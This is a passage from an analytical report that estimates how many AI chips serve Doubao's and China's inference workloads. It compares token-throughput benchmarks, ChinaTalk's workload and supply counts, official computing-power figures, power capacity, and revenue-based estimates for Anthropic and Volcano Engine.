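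A benchmark on the same type of rack gives a fourth result. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs MI325X*, a GB200 running R1 with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens processes 7,073 tokens a second when each user receives 37 a second. That figure almost certainly includes input. If it covered only output, each chip would process nearly 64,000 tokens a second in total, which would take about 94% of its peak 8-bit speed, not counting attention. At 7,073 tokens a second per chip, Doubao would need about 295,000 GB200s, or 745,000 H100e.

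| Source of the rate | Tokens per chip-hour | Chips for 180 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, enterprise API use | 0.8 million per H100e | 9.4 million H100e |
| SemiAnalysis, R1 on GB200 | 10 million per H100e | 745,000 H100e |
| DeepSeek, production average | 17.8 million per H800 | 420,000 H800s |
| Epoch AI, 128,000-token inputs | 27 million per H100e | 280,000 H100e |
| Epoch AI, 8,000-token inputs | 75 million per H100e | 100,000 H100e |

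The highest result is about ninety times the lowest. DeepSeek's row already accounts for unused capacity over a normal day, while the SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI rows assume that every chip runs at full capacity. A service running at 50% of capacity would need twice as many chips as those rows show.

### Why ChinaTalk's rate gives so many chips

ChinaTalk's rate accounts for most of the spread, since it is about 22 times lower than DeepSeek's. It is also the least suitable for Doubao, because ChinaTalk uses it only for business customers' API use. ChinaTalk starts from OpenAI's disclosure that around 200 organisations each use over 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 use over 10 billion. Those minimum volumes add up to about 288 trillion tokens a year, which at 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour gives ChinaTalk's result of 41,000 H100e.

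The article doesn't tie the rate to a particular model or request length. OpenAI's frontier models may need several times as much compute per token as DeepSeek's, which would explain part of the difference. The 0.8 million may also have originally referred to output tokens. DeepSeek generated 3.9 million output tokens per chip-hour averaged over all its chips, so the gap would then be fivefold instead of 22-fold. In that case, Doubao would need about 1 million H100e, assuming eight input tokens for each output token.

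ChinaTalk's own estimate for consumers implies a much higher rate. It estimates that 300 million casual users, at about 1,000 tokens a day each, need only about 1,000 H100e. That is 12.5 million tokens per H100e-hour, about 16 times its rate for businesses and not far below DeepSeek's. At that rate, Doubao's volume would imply 600,000 H100e.

It is reasonable to discard the result of 9.4 million H100e, which is more than three times ChinaTalk's own estimate for all of China. It assumes a rate of 0.8 million tokens an hour per chip, or 222 a second. Real hardware can be that slow. In SemiAnalysis' tests, an H100 running R1 falls below that rate when every user must receive 50 tokens a second. But a company with ByteDance's traffic has every reason to avoid such an inefficient set-up.

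### Why DeepSeek and Epoch AI differ

Model size explains little of the remaining gap between 420,000 chips and 100,000. R1 activates 37 billion parameters per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528*, compared with 32 billion for Kimi K2.6.

The two sources also describe different kinds of traffic. DeepSeek processed 3.6 input tokens for each output token. If it had processed eight, at the same speed in each stage, its rate would have been higher and Doubao's volume would have needed about 325,000 H800s. Adjusting for caching would instead raise the requirement, because 56% of DeepSeek's input was cached and Epoch AI's model has no cached input. If cached tokens took no compute and DeepSeek had had none, Doubao's volume would have needed about 585,000 H800s.

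On comparable traffic, Epoch AI's rate per H100e is nearly six times DeepSeek's. Numerical precision accounts for up to a factor of two of that gap. Epoch AI's racks handle the weights in 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips do twice as fast as 8-bit, but their H100e rating is based only on their 8-bit speed. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the work and 16-bit for attention.

That leaves a factor of about three. Some of it comes from idle periods in DeepSeek's day, and some may come from better software and the faster links inside a 72-chip rack. But Epoch AI's rate is probably also too high. In its corrected model, a GB200 processes about 50,000 input and output tokens a second, seven times what SemiAnalysis measured for R1. Differences in precision and active parameters explain a factor of 2.3, which again leaves about three, and idle periods can't explain the rest because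 the benchmark had none. R1's more demanding attention mechanism may explain part of it.

Request length alone could close much of the gap. With 128,000-token inputs, Epoch AI's rate falls by nearly two-thirds, and the requirement rises to 280,000 H100e.

Chips differ in inference throughput by more than their H100e ratings do. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports that a B300 produces 1,779 tokens a second when each user receives 50 a second. The GB200 rack produces 6,529 per chip at almost the same speed per user, although both chips belong to the Blackwell generation. This is probably because the rack connects 72 chips directly, while B300s usually come in servers of eight. Chips also differ in how much throughput they lose when they serve each user faster. Going from 37 to 49 tokens a second per user reduces the GB200's throughput by 8%, but that of AMD's MI325X by 47%.

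Measuring capacity in H100e creates a further problem for China. An H20 counts as only about 0.15 H100e, yet it may decode as quickly as an H800. DeepSeek's figures imply that about 244,000 of Doubao's 420,000 chips would run decode. If these were H20s, they would count as only about 36,000 H100e, and the whole service as about 212,000, roughly half as many, while still processing the same number of tokens.

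Without ChinaTalk's enterprise rate, the estimates range from 100,000 to 745,000 H100e. DeepSeek's rate is the best starting point because it comes from a large Chinese service with real users, a cache and uneven traffic. A few hundred thousand chips is a reasonable estimate of what Doubao needs, but the true number could be several times higher or lower.

### Which facts would narrow the range

Short of publishing its chip-hours, ByteDance could help most by dividing the 180 trillion tokens into cached input, uncached input and output, because the number of chips needed depends heavily on the mix. At DeepSeek's speeds, Doubao would need about 143,000 H800s if all its traffic were coding requests, each with 25,000 input tokens, 80% of them cached, and 1,000 output tokens. It would need about 1 million if all its traffic were short questions, each with 500 uncached input tokens and 2,000 tokens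 of reasoning and answer. These estimates leave out the extra time that attention takes in longer requests, which would raise the lower number somewhat.

Model size matters almost as much. ByteDance launched Doubao 2.1 in two versions, a flagship called Pro and a lighter one called Turbo, according to 张 in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*. The 180 trillion figure covers every Doubao model, so an analyst who knew only the Pro version's size could still get the chip estimate wrong by a large factor if the free app ran mostly on smaller models. The breakdown by type of token would be useful only if it covered each model separately, because a small model may handle most of the short questions and a large one most of the code.

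The exact list of chips matters somewhat less if the analyst knows their generation and whether they are in large racks or small servers. For open models, public benchmarks can supply the remaining figures. ByteDance's main models are closed, so the analyst would still have to substitute an open model of similar size.

Converting a capacity rating in tokens to a chip count requires the same details. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Token Factory Reaches Daily Capacity of 1.4 Trillion Tokens* (2026) describes a computing centre that finishes half of its tasks within six seconds and aims to reach 10 trillion tokens a day. Serving Doubao's volume would take about 129 centres of the current size. But 1.4 trillion tokens a day could require 73,000 H100e at ChinaTalk's rate, 3,300 H800s at DeepSeek's, or fewer than 800 H100e at Epoch AI's. With the site's chip count and the model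 and request length behind its rating, analysts could calculate a rate for a Chinese facility in 2026 instead of relying on DeepSeek's from early 2025.

### Comparisons over time

Any rate of tokens per chip goes out of date quickly. DeepSeek's figures are 16 months older than Doubao's 180 trillion, and both software and chips improved in between. vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for serving models, reported that H200s running DeepSeek's model had reached a sustained 2,200 tokens a second each in conditions close to production, up significantly from earlier results. In the most extreme case, SemiAnalysis found that AMD's engineers made DeepSeek V4 run more than 100 times faster on the company's chips within 26 days of the model's release. Most of that gain made up for a very poor start, but an estimate of chip numbers based on a first-week benchmark would have been a hundred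 times too high.

With such gains, token volume can grow faster than the number of chips. Doubao's volume rose elevenfold between May 2025 and June 2026. At a constant 17.8 million tokens per chip-hour, ByteDance would have needed about 38,000 chips at the start and 420,000 at the end. If the rate had tripled over that period, ByteDance would have needed only 140,000 at the end, less than four times as many as at the start.

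Epoch AI avoids this problem by holding the model and the request length fixed. It estimates that the world's inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, through both more chips and better ones. Reported token volumes have been growing about tenfold a year, but this doesn't show that the world was running out of capacity, because companies could serve many of the new tokens with smaller models or from a cache.

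A company can use an efficiency gain to run a larger model, longer reasoning or faster replies, so its tokens per chip-hour may stay flat or even fall. An analyst who assumes a steady yearly improvement could therefore be wrong in either direction. To compare how many chips Doubao used in two years, the analyst would need a separate rate for each year, from a service with similar models and traffic. DeepSeek's data from a single day in February 2025 provides only one of these rates.

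## Do estimates from tokens agree with counts of chips?

In spring 2026, ChinaTalk estimated China's stock of AI chips by two methods. Aqib Zakaria counted the chips that Chinese companies had bought, made, smuggled in or rented abroad. Nick Corvino worked out how many chips China would need for everything it does with AI. They didn't share their work with each other until both had finished, and each arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk's later article *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* says the two methods "converged". Two problems weaken this agreement as evidence. More than a third of Zakaria's chips are outside China, so the totals may not measure the same thing, and Corvino's last step seems to double his result, which would be a large error.

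### What China's workloads need

Corvino estimates that inference in China keeps 237,000 H100e running around the clock. He divides this by 55%, the share of deployed inference chips that he thinks are busy at any moment, and adds a pool of 128,000 for training. Then he divides the sum by 20%, his utilisation figure for every chip China has acquired:

$$\frac{237{,}000}{0.55} + 128{,}000 \approx 558{,}000 \qquad\qquad \frac{558{,}000}{0.20} \approx 2.8 \text{ million}$$

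Corvino's estimate of 237,000 H100e is a sum of assumed workloads. It doesn't use the official count of 140 trillion tokens a day, so a reader could point out that the two didn't fit. The largest item is 50,000 H100e for Chinese businesses' API use, which Corvino set at 40% of his estimate for American businesses. He allows another 30,000 for the recommendation systems of apps such as Douyin and Taobao. He also allows 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial systems, and is least confident in that number.

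For training, he starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and adds 50%, because he suspects that Chinese labs understate their compute. He then assumes several large runs a year at each of five big companies, plus smaller programmes elsewhere. The total is 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip supplies 2,336 hours a year, so training needs about 128,000 chips.

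The published range of 1.9 to 5.6 million H100e reflects only the choice of whole-fleet utilisation, 30% or 10%, in the last division. Corvino also considers anything from 40% to 70% plausible for deployed inference chips. Varying both gives a range of 1.6 to 7.2 million, which still excludes uncertainty about the workloads themselves.

### Idle chips counted twice

Corvino defines whole-fleet utilisation as the share of all purchased chips that are doing anything at a given moment. To get the size of the fleet, one should therefore divide the number of *running* chips by 20%. The 558,000 also includes idle ones. By his own assumptions, about 194,000 of the inference chips are idle at any moment, and the training pool's 298 million hours a year keep an average of only 34,000 chips busy. Counting only the running chips gives

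$$\frac{237{,}000 + 34{,}000}{0.20} \approx 1.4 \text{ million H100e}$$

ChinaTalk's articles don't make this correction. With it, the estimate is 0.9 million at 30% utilisation and 2.7 million at 10%, so the original central estimate falls just outside the corrected range.

If Corvino meant the 20% as the share of chips installed in working clusters, nothing would be counted twice, but four-fifths of China's chips would have to be in transit, in reserve or otherwise out of service, which is hard to believe. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide, or 60% to 80%, were operational at the end of 2025. If the same share of China's chips were operational, 558,000 in service would imply a total of less than 1 million.

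The 20% figure is also somewhat circular. Knowing what share of a fleet is running requires knowing the fleet's size or having a good sample of it. Corvino had neither, so he relied on other people's estimates of utilisation. If those people had a rough idea of how many chips China owned, their estimates would already reflect it, and the match with Zakaria's count would be less surprising.

The corrected figure could easily be too low, because some of the workload estimates look small. They put all AI training in China at an average of 34,000 H100e, while Anthropic alone probably had over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025 and spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. At 20% utilisation, every extra 100,000 running chips adds 500,000 chips to the total.

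### What China has bought, made, smuggled and rented

Zakaria's count has four parts. The table sets them beside the nearest figures from Epoch AI, all in H100e.

| Source of the chips | ChinaTalk | ChinaTalk's 90% range | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 400,000 (Nvidia only) |
| Made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | About 700,000 (Huawei only) |
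| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 660,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Not counted |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** | **About 1.8 million** |

Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is also about 1.8 million. The two totals are only partly independent, though, because Zakaria took his figures for legal purchases and Huawei chips from Epoch AI. Those two categories make up nearly two-thirds of the chips he estimates are in China.

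The smuggling figures are more independent, although both draw on an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the flow of smuggled chips in two ways. Indictments and news reports about chips leaving legitimate supply chains suggest about 530,000 H100e, after an adjustment for undetected cases. The number of sellers in China and the size of their deals suggest about 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

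Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100e in the known allegations of diversion. A single discovery can therefore change these estimates a lot, as when prosecutors announced the Supermicro case and Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. Trade statistics offer some further evidence of diversion. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

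Rented chips are the largest and least certain part of Zakaria's count. Each known deal is small. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, it would take 27 such deals to reach Zakaria's figure for rented chips. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026), Cassia King gives a possible range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e and considers the low end likely if press reports are accurate.

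Whether to include these chips depends on what the count is for. Renting them is legal under American law, and many Chinese customers have reserved them for five to seven years, so they add to what Chinese companies can run today. They would be much less dependable in a confrontation with the United States. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, although Zakaria thought that delays over long distances would probably rule out large-scale training on these chips.

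The comparison with Corvino should exclude most of the rented chips, because his 20% refers to chips that China has purchased. The matching supply figure is therefore about 1.8 million. His published estimate of 2.8 million is about 50% above that, and the corrected estimate of 1.4 million is about 25% below it. The ranges are wide enough that neither gap shows that a method has failed.

### China's share of the world's chips

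The choice of which chips to count also explains why published figures for China's share differ more than threefold.

| What is counted | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|
| Computing power bought through official channels, end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| Computing power delivered to or made in China since 2022 | About 10% |
| Computing power that China owns or rents, early 2026 | About 14% |
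| Computing power of known AI supercomputers, early 2025 | 15% |
| Number of AI chips, regardless of power | About 18% |

The lowest estimate of China's share, 5%, comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It equals a little over 1 million H100e and leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and those of every Chinese maker except Huawei. Adding Epoch AI's smuggling estimate and Zakaria's 200,000 H100e for the smaller Chinese makers brings it to almost 2 million H100e, or about 10% of the world total. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data at the end of April 2026, so the 5% is out of date as an estimate of the chips in China.

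The second row gives the same 10% by a different method. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a database built from customs records and Chinese production. 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that this approach works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. 何 also reports that China has 18% of chips by number, a higher share because Chinese buyers rely on weaker chips. The 14% is ChinaTalk's 2.8 million divided by 20 million. The 15% comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a dataset of individual machines that could easily over-represent countries whose machines are better documented.

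### The official figure for computing power

CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports the Chinese government's own supply figure, 1.59 million petaflops of "intelligent" computing power at the end of 2025. Officials give this figure at 16-bit precision. An H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops at that precision, half its 8-bit speed, so the official total equals about 1.6 million H100e. That is close to both supply counts for chips inside China and far below 2.8 million.

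Later figures are higher. CGTN (2026) gives 1.88 million petaflops (1.9 million H100e) for the end of March. A national monitoring platform had connected 1.37 million of those petaflops. For the end of June, the National Bureau of Statistics of China published a total equal to 2.2 million H100e. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the head of a state data institute gave a figure equal to 2.4 million H100e for the same date.

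The rapid growth of the series is a reason for caution. The official annual growth rate of 177% implies that the total was only about 0.8 million H100e in June 2025 and then doubled by December. Official Nvidia exports had paused by then, so the increase would have had to come from Chinese chips, smuggling and older purchases only then entering service. The government may also have started counting more facilities. It is also unclear whether companies report smuggled chips to the government, though they have no obvious legal reason to hide them, since selling such chips isn't illegal within China.

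### Reported tokens against counted chips

A reader calculated that processing 140 trillion tokens a day would take 7.3 million H100e at Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens per chip-hour. That is far more than China had by any of these counts. At DeepSeek's average of 17.8 million tokens per chip-hour, the same volume would need only about 328,000 H800s in service, each equal to one H100e.

The lower result is close to Corvino's. Removing recommendation, surveillance and similar systems from his inference total leaves about 162,000 running chips, or 295,000 deployed ones. The ChinaTalk reader's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt the rate of 0.8 million, but not the overall size of his inference estimate.

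The broader token count for June 2026, 500 trillion a day, is harder to reconcile with the chip counts. At DeepSeek's rate, serving that many tokens would take about 1.2 million H800s, or roughly half of the official computing power for that month. China could have done this if its chips were much busier than Corvino assumes. More likely, newer software and smaller models had raised the number of tokens per chip, or the count includes many cached tokens.

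Corvino's projections for 2026 have the same problem, because they assume that China's need for chips grows in proportion to its inference. By his method, fivefold growth in inference would require 11 million H100e by the end of the year, and fourfold growth about 9 million. According to the CAICT monitoring report, token volume grew nearly fourfold in the first half of 2026 alone, but officially reported computing power rose by only 37% or 51%, depending on the June figure used.

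Even a perfect count in H100e would leave some of the disagreement between token estimates and chip counts unexplained. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity of the world's chips to serve AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The difference comes from memory and the links between chips, which H100e does not measure.

### The same comparison for the United States

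American chip counts are more reliable because companies report revenue and capital spending. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly 14 million H100e, of which Google had about 5 million. These counts are by owner, and some of the chips are in other countries. The United States has received 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022.

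At DeepSeek's rate, Google's 105 trillion tokens a day in May 2026 would need about 246,000 chips, or 5% of what Google owned five months earlier. At 0.8 million tokens per chip-hour, they would need 5.5 million chips, which is more than the whole fleet. Google also uses its chips to train models and rank search results, and rents some to customers. It says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which handles paid Gemini use as well as other companies' models.

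Corvino's method would also give a low estimate for the United States. If China's 50,000 H100e for business use is 40% of the American level, American businesses need only 125,000. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Training and ChatGPT use much of that, but 125,000 still looks small for a whole country's business customers. Part of the 125,000 is a deliberate minimum that Corvino calculated for OpenAI's large customers. Since he derives China's largest inference item from the American figure, that item is probably too low as well.

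### Electricity as a third check

Power capacity avoids the problem of utilisation, because a data centre needs enough power for all its chips whether or not they are busy. OpenAI disclosed using 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, by assuming that OpenAI's chips match Nvidia's sales mix. A separate estimate divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion by rental prices and gives 1.64 million. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000. Comparing them is a better cross-check than ChinaTalk's, because the main inputs are reported quantities and the two calculations share fewer assumptions.

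The method also works reasonably well for CoreWeave, an American cloud company. Epoch AI uses the company's disclosures and Nvidia's sales mix to estimate its installed chips at 781,000 H100e. Applying the ratio of computing power to electricity at a large data centre in Texas gives 734,000.

There doesn't seem to be a public figure for the power capacity of China's AI data centres alone. The government reports more than 13.73 million standard racks, but these include ordinary computing. A power figure would also be harder to convert to H100e, because China's chips are so varied. By Epoch AI's server specifications, an A100 needs about 2,600 watts per H100e, while a GB200 needs about 725. The 1.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China could therefore need between 1.3 and 4.7 gigawatts. Without a list of chip types, a national power figure between about 2.0 and 3.6 gigawatts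 would fit both 1.4 million and 2.8 million H100e. A figure outside that range would rule out one of them.

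## What does inference revenue show about capacity?

A company that sells access to AI models has to pay for the chips that run them, so its accounts offer another way to estimate how many chips it uses. Listed companies are legally liable for their financial reports, while nobody checks their token counts. But only some AI revenue comes from inference, and the number of chips needed to earn a dollar differs between kinds of revenue.

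| Kind of revenue | What the customer pays for | What it shows about chips |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-cloud revenue | Storage, databases and security as well as AI | Little without a breakdown |
| Chip rental | Time on chips, whether busy or idle | How many chips customers have reserved |
| Chip sales | The hardware itself | How many chips customers bought that quarter |
| Per-token sales | Tokens processed | How much paid work the chips did, if prices are known |
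| Subscriptions | Access up to a usage limit | Little, since light and heavy users pay the same fee |
| Advertising | Ads beside free services | Almost nothing |

Google Cloud's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 combined sales of TPU systems with the rest of its business. The total was $30.7 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. TPU systems combine Google's chips with networking and software, and customers can now install them in their own data centres. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to the growth but gave no amount. Pichai reported that Cloud revenue in the previous quarter had grown 82% from a year earlier. If everything except the TPU systems had kept growing at that rate, it would have brought in $27.6 billion,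 leaving about $3 billion for the systems. That is only a guess, because growth in the rest of the business may have sped up too.

Selling a chip also puts several years of its use into one quarter's revenue. A chip rented at $2 an hour brings in about $4,400 a quarter, so selling one for, for example, $20,000 adds as much revenue that quarter as renting out four or five. After the sale, the chip serves tokens in the customer's building, and any further revenue from it appears in the customer's accounts.

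Adding up the revenue of several companies counts the same work more than once. A programmer pays for a coding app, the app's maker pays Anthropic for tokens, and Anthropic pays Google for chips. All three payments are for the same chip time.

Advertising revenue is the least useful kind of revenue for estimating inference capacity. Google's search revenue grew 17% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while its token total across all surfaces grew nearly sevenfold in the year to May. Ads pay for much of that inference, but nobody could have estimated the growth in tokens from ad revenue.

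### Backlog is a promise

Cloud companies also report their backlog, the value of signed contracts they have yet to fulfil. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud Q3 revenue surges 34% as backlog hits $155 billion* gives Google Cloud's backlog for the third quarter of 2025, which was about ten times that quarter's revenue. Backlog covers what a company has promised to supply over many years, often with chips that have not been made yet.

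The buyer's commitments show the timing more clearly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all on compute and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion with Google's cloud. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the company's stock-market filing, only $69.8 billion, or 8%, is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about half is due between 2031 and 2045.

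At $2 per H100e-hour, one H100e costs $17,520 a year to rent. The part of the $895.4 billion due within a year would cover the rent on about 4 million H100e. Treating the full sum as one year's rent would put Anthropic's capacity at 51 million H100e, but the whole world had only about 20 million at the end of 2025.

Some of the promised capacity may never exist. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) examined $630 billion in infrastructure deals. Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of them by value, but it may be able to cancel the rest. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If they did, Anthropic's revenue would fall, but it would keep paying for the chips, and the country's capacity would stay the same.

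### From revenue to chips

To estimate the chips that serve paying customers, an analyst can work out what the service cost and divide by the cost of running one chip:

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{revenue} \times (1 - \text{gross margin}) \times \text{share of cost spent on chips}}{\text{cost of a chip-hour} \times \text{hours in the period}}$$

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of providing the service, which normally excludes training. The cost of a chip-hour and the share of cost spent on compute have to cover the same items. A rental price already includes electricity, the building and the supplier's profit, so the analyst should use it with the share of cost that goes to renting compute. If the cost of a chip-hour covers only the hardware, the share should too. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost.

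Anthropic is the best American company for estimating capacity from revenue, because its filing gives quarterly revenue and compute costs. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, it had revenue of $16.956 billion and spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure. That spending includes training, so Anthropic spent less than $9.863 billion on the compute that served customers.

Estimates of Anthropic's gross margin vary widely. Before the company published its accounts, PitchBook (2026) put the margin at about 44% for the second quarter. On revenue of $11.6 billion, that would mean a cost of about $6.5 billion. But the filing showed only $5.6 billion of compute costs that quarter, including training, so 44% looks too low unless Anthropic had large serving costs other than compute. Galileo Research (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that the margin on inference rose from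 38% to over 70% as annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $44 billion. The highest figure is the 85% in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

The cost of a chip-hour also has to be assumed. DeepSeek used $2 for an H800 in early 2025. Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI had 1.64 million H100e on cloud spending of $16.3 billion works out to a little over $1 per H100e-hour if the fleet was that large all year, and more if it grew to that size. Newer chips tend to be cheaper per unit of computing power, but short-term rental can be expensive. The table uses $1 to $3 and assumes that the whole cost of serving went to renting compute.

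| Assumption about serving | Cost in the quarter | H100e at $1 an hour | At $2 | At $3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% gross margin | $2.5 billion | 1.2 million | 580,000 | 380,000 |
| 70% gross margin | $5.1 billion | 2.3 million | 1.2 million | 770,000 |
| All compute spending, including training | $9.9 billion | 4.5 million | 2.2 million | 1.5 million |

A reasonable central estimate is that Anthropic paid for about 1.2 million H100e to serve customers, but the true number could be a third of that or twice as many. The estimate in the last row doesn't depend on revenue or gross margin, and its range is only threefold. It is the better estimate of all the chips available to Anthropic. It also fits reasonably well with Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic had over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, given how fast the company was growing.

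Anthropic pays rent on idle chips too, so these numbers include them and are closer to capacity than an estimate from tokens would be.

A single price for chip time is a simplification. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, more than half of its compute spending in the quarter, on short-term deals that cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones, according to the filing quoted by Rijo. If chips cost $3 an hour on short-term deals and $1.50 on the others, the short-term deals would have taken just over half of the money but supplied only a third of the chips. The total would still be about 2.2 million, but an analyst who compared quarters at a constant $2 would overstate how many chips Anthropic had added.

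The ratio of compute costs to revenue changes even faster. According to Sacra, Anthropic spent $1.72 on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025 and 58 cents in the third quarter of 2026. Applying the 2025 ratio to the 2026 revenue would overstate the compute bill about threefold. SemiAnalysis estimates that the margin rose from 38% to 70%. If revenue grew nearly fivefold over the same period, the cost of serving customers grew only about 2.4-fold.

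For OpenAI, an estimate based on revenue would miss most of the chips. In a year when OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, its costs were $34 billion and close to half of that went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, exceeded OpenAI's revenue. At a gross margin of 50%, the formula would give only $6.5 billion of spending, because it leaves out training and research.

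Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures aren't directly comparable either. Anthropic reports revenue before paying the partners that run its models, while OpenAI reports it after such payments (Evans 2026, *31 June 2026*). If a customer paid $100 and the partner kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI $80 for the same work.

Revenue is still useful for estimating Anthropic's token volume, since the company publishes no regular token count. Usage-based charges made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If that share held in the third quarter, they brought in about $146 million a day. A coding request with 25,000 uncached input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs an average of $4.62 per million tokens on Anthropic's Opus 5.5. At that price, customers would have paid for about 32 trillion tokens a day, the same as Google's API volume in July. Even if the revenue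 figure is exact, the estimate varies about fivefold with the model assumed, from 13 trillion tokens a day if customers used only the more expensive Fable 5.1 to 63 trillion if they used only the cheaper Sonnet 5.5. Caching or discounts would raise all three estimates.

### DeepSeek's 545% margin

An analyst without a revenue figure might multiply tokens by list prices, but this gives only theoretical revenue. DeepSeek did this for the day in February 2025 for which it disclosed figures, and reported a "theoretical" profit of 545% of its costs. The tokens came to $562,027 at R1's list prices, while the 1,814 chips, at $2 an hour each, cost about $87,000. The difference is 5.45 times the cost, equivalent to a gross margin of 84.5%.

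DeepSeek added that its actual revenue was substantially lower because some of the tokens came from its V3 model, whose list prices were half of R1's, and because it gave discounts at night and charged nothing for its website and app. It didn't publish the actual figure. If customers paid for a quarter of the tokens, at half of R1's prices on average, revenue would have been about $70,000, and DeepSeek would have lost money that day.

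The chips did the same work either way, but the formula would undercount them. An analyst who combined the $70,000 with the theoretical margin of 84.5% would estimate a serving cost of $10,900, or about 230 chips instead of 1,814. Revenue and margin therefore have to come from the same accounts, and a margin based on list prices is safe to use only with revenue based on list prices.

### What Volcano Engine earns per token

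ByteDance has the largest known gap between tokens and revenue. At the end of 2025, Volcano Engine set a revenue target of 10 billion yuan for 2026. The target covers only model-as-a-service (MaaS), the sale of access to models through the cloud, as CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) makes clear. It leaves out chip rental and the rest of the cloud business. Spread over the 120 trillion tokens a day that Doubao was processing in March, it comes to

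$$\frac{10 \text{ billion yuan}}{120 \text{ trillion} \times 365} \approx 0.23 \text{ yuan per million tokens}$$

Volcano Engine raised its annual MaaS revenue target to 15 billion yuan in April, according to ITBear's *火山引擎MaaS年营收目标调高至150亿元* (2026), which puts its actual MaaS revenue for 2025 at only about 1.5 billion yuan. The higher target does not change the average revenue per token if Doubao's token volume also rises by half, as it did by June. Volcano Engine has since raised the target again, according to *火山和阿里MaaS“双第一”的虚与实* from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体.

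Actual revenue gives the same result. C114's *报告称中国MaaS市场暴增近9倍* (2026) reports that IDC put China's MaaS market at 10.63 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 and Volcano Engine's share at 45.1%, or about 4.8 billion yuan. ByteDance's published figures imply, by interpolation, that Doubao processed roughly 21,000 trillion tokens in that half-year, so Volcano Engine earned about 0.23 yuan per million tokens.

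Caching can't explain an average that low. Doubao 2.1 Pro's cheapest tokens, cached input, cost 1.2 yuan per million, five times that average. If customers had paid that price for every token, 120 trillion a day would bring in more than 50 billion yuan a year. ByteDance has cheaper models, and big customers presumably get discounts, but prices would have to be extremely low to explain the gap unless a lot of use is unbilled.

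IDC's count suggests that most of Doubao's tokens are unbilled. It found that all the companies in China's MaaS market together processed 2,857.9 trillion tokens in the half-year, or about 16 trillion a day. Even if Volcano Engine had handled all of them, they would have been only about 13% of Doubao's volume. If it had handled 49.5%, the share IDC gave it for 2025, its tokens would have been less than 7%, and it would have earned about 3.4 yuan per million tokens sold, a fairly normal price. The other tokens presumably come from the free Doubao app, ByteDance's other products and its employees. IDC may also define tokens more narrowly than ByteDance does, for example by leaving out cached ones.

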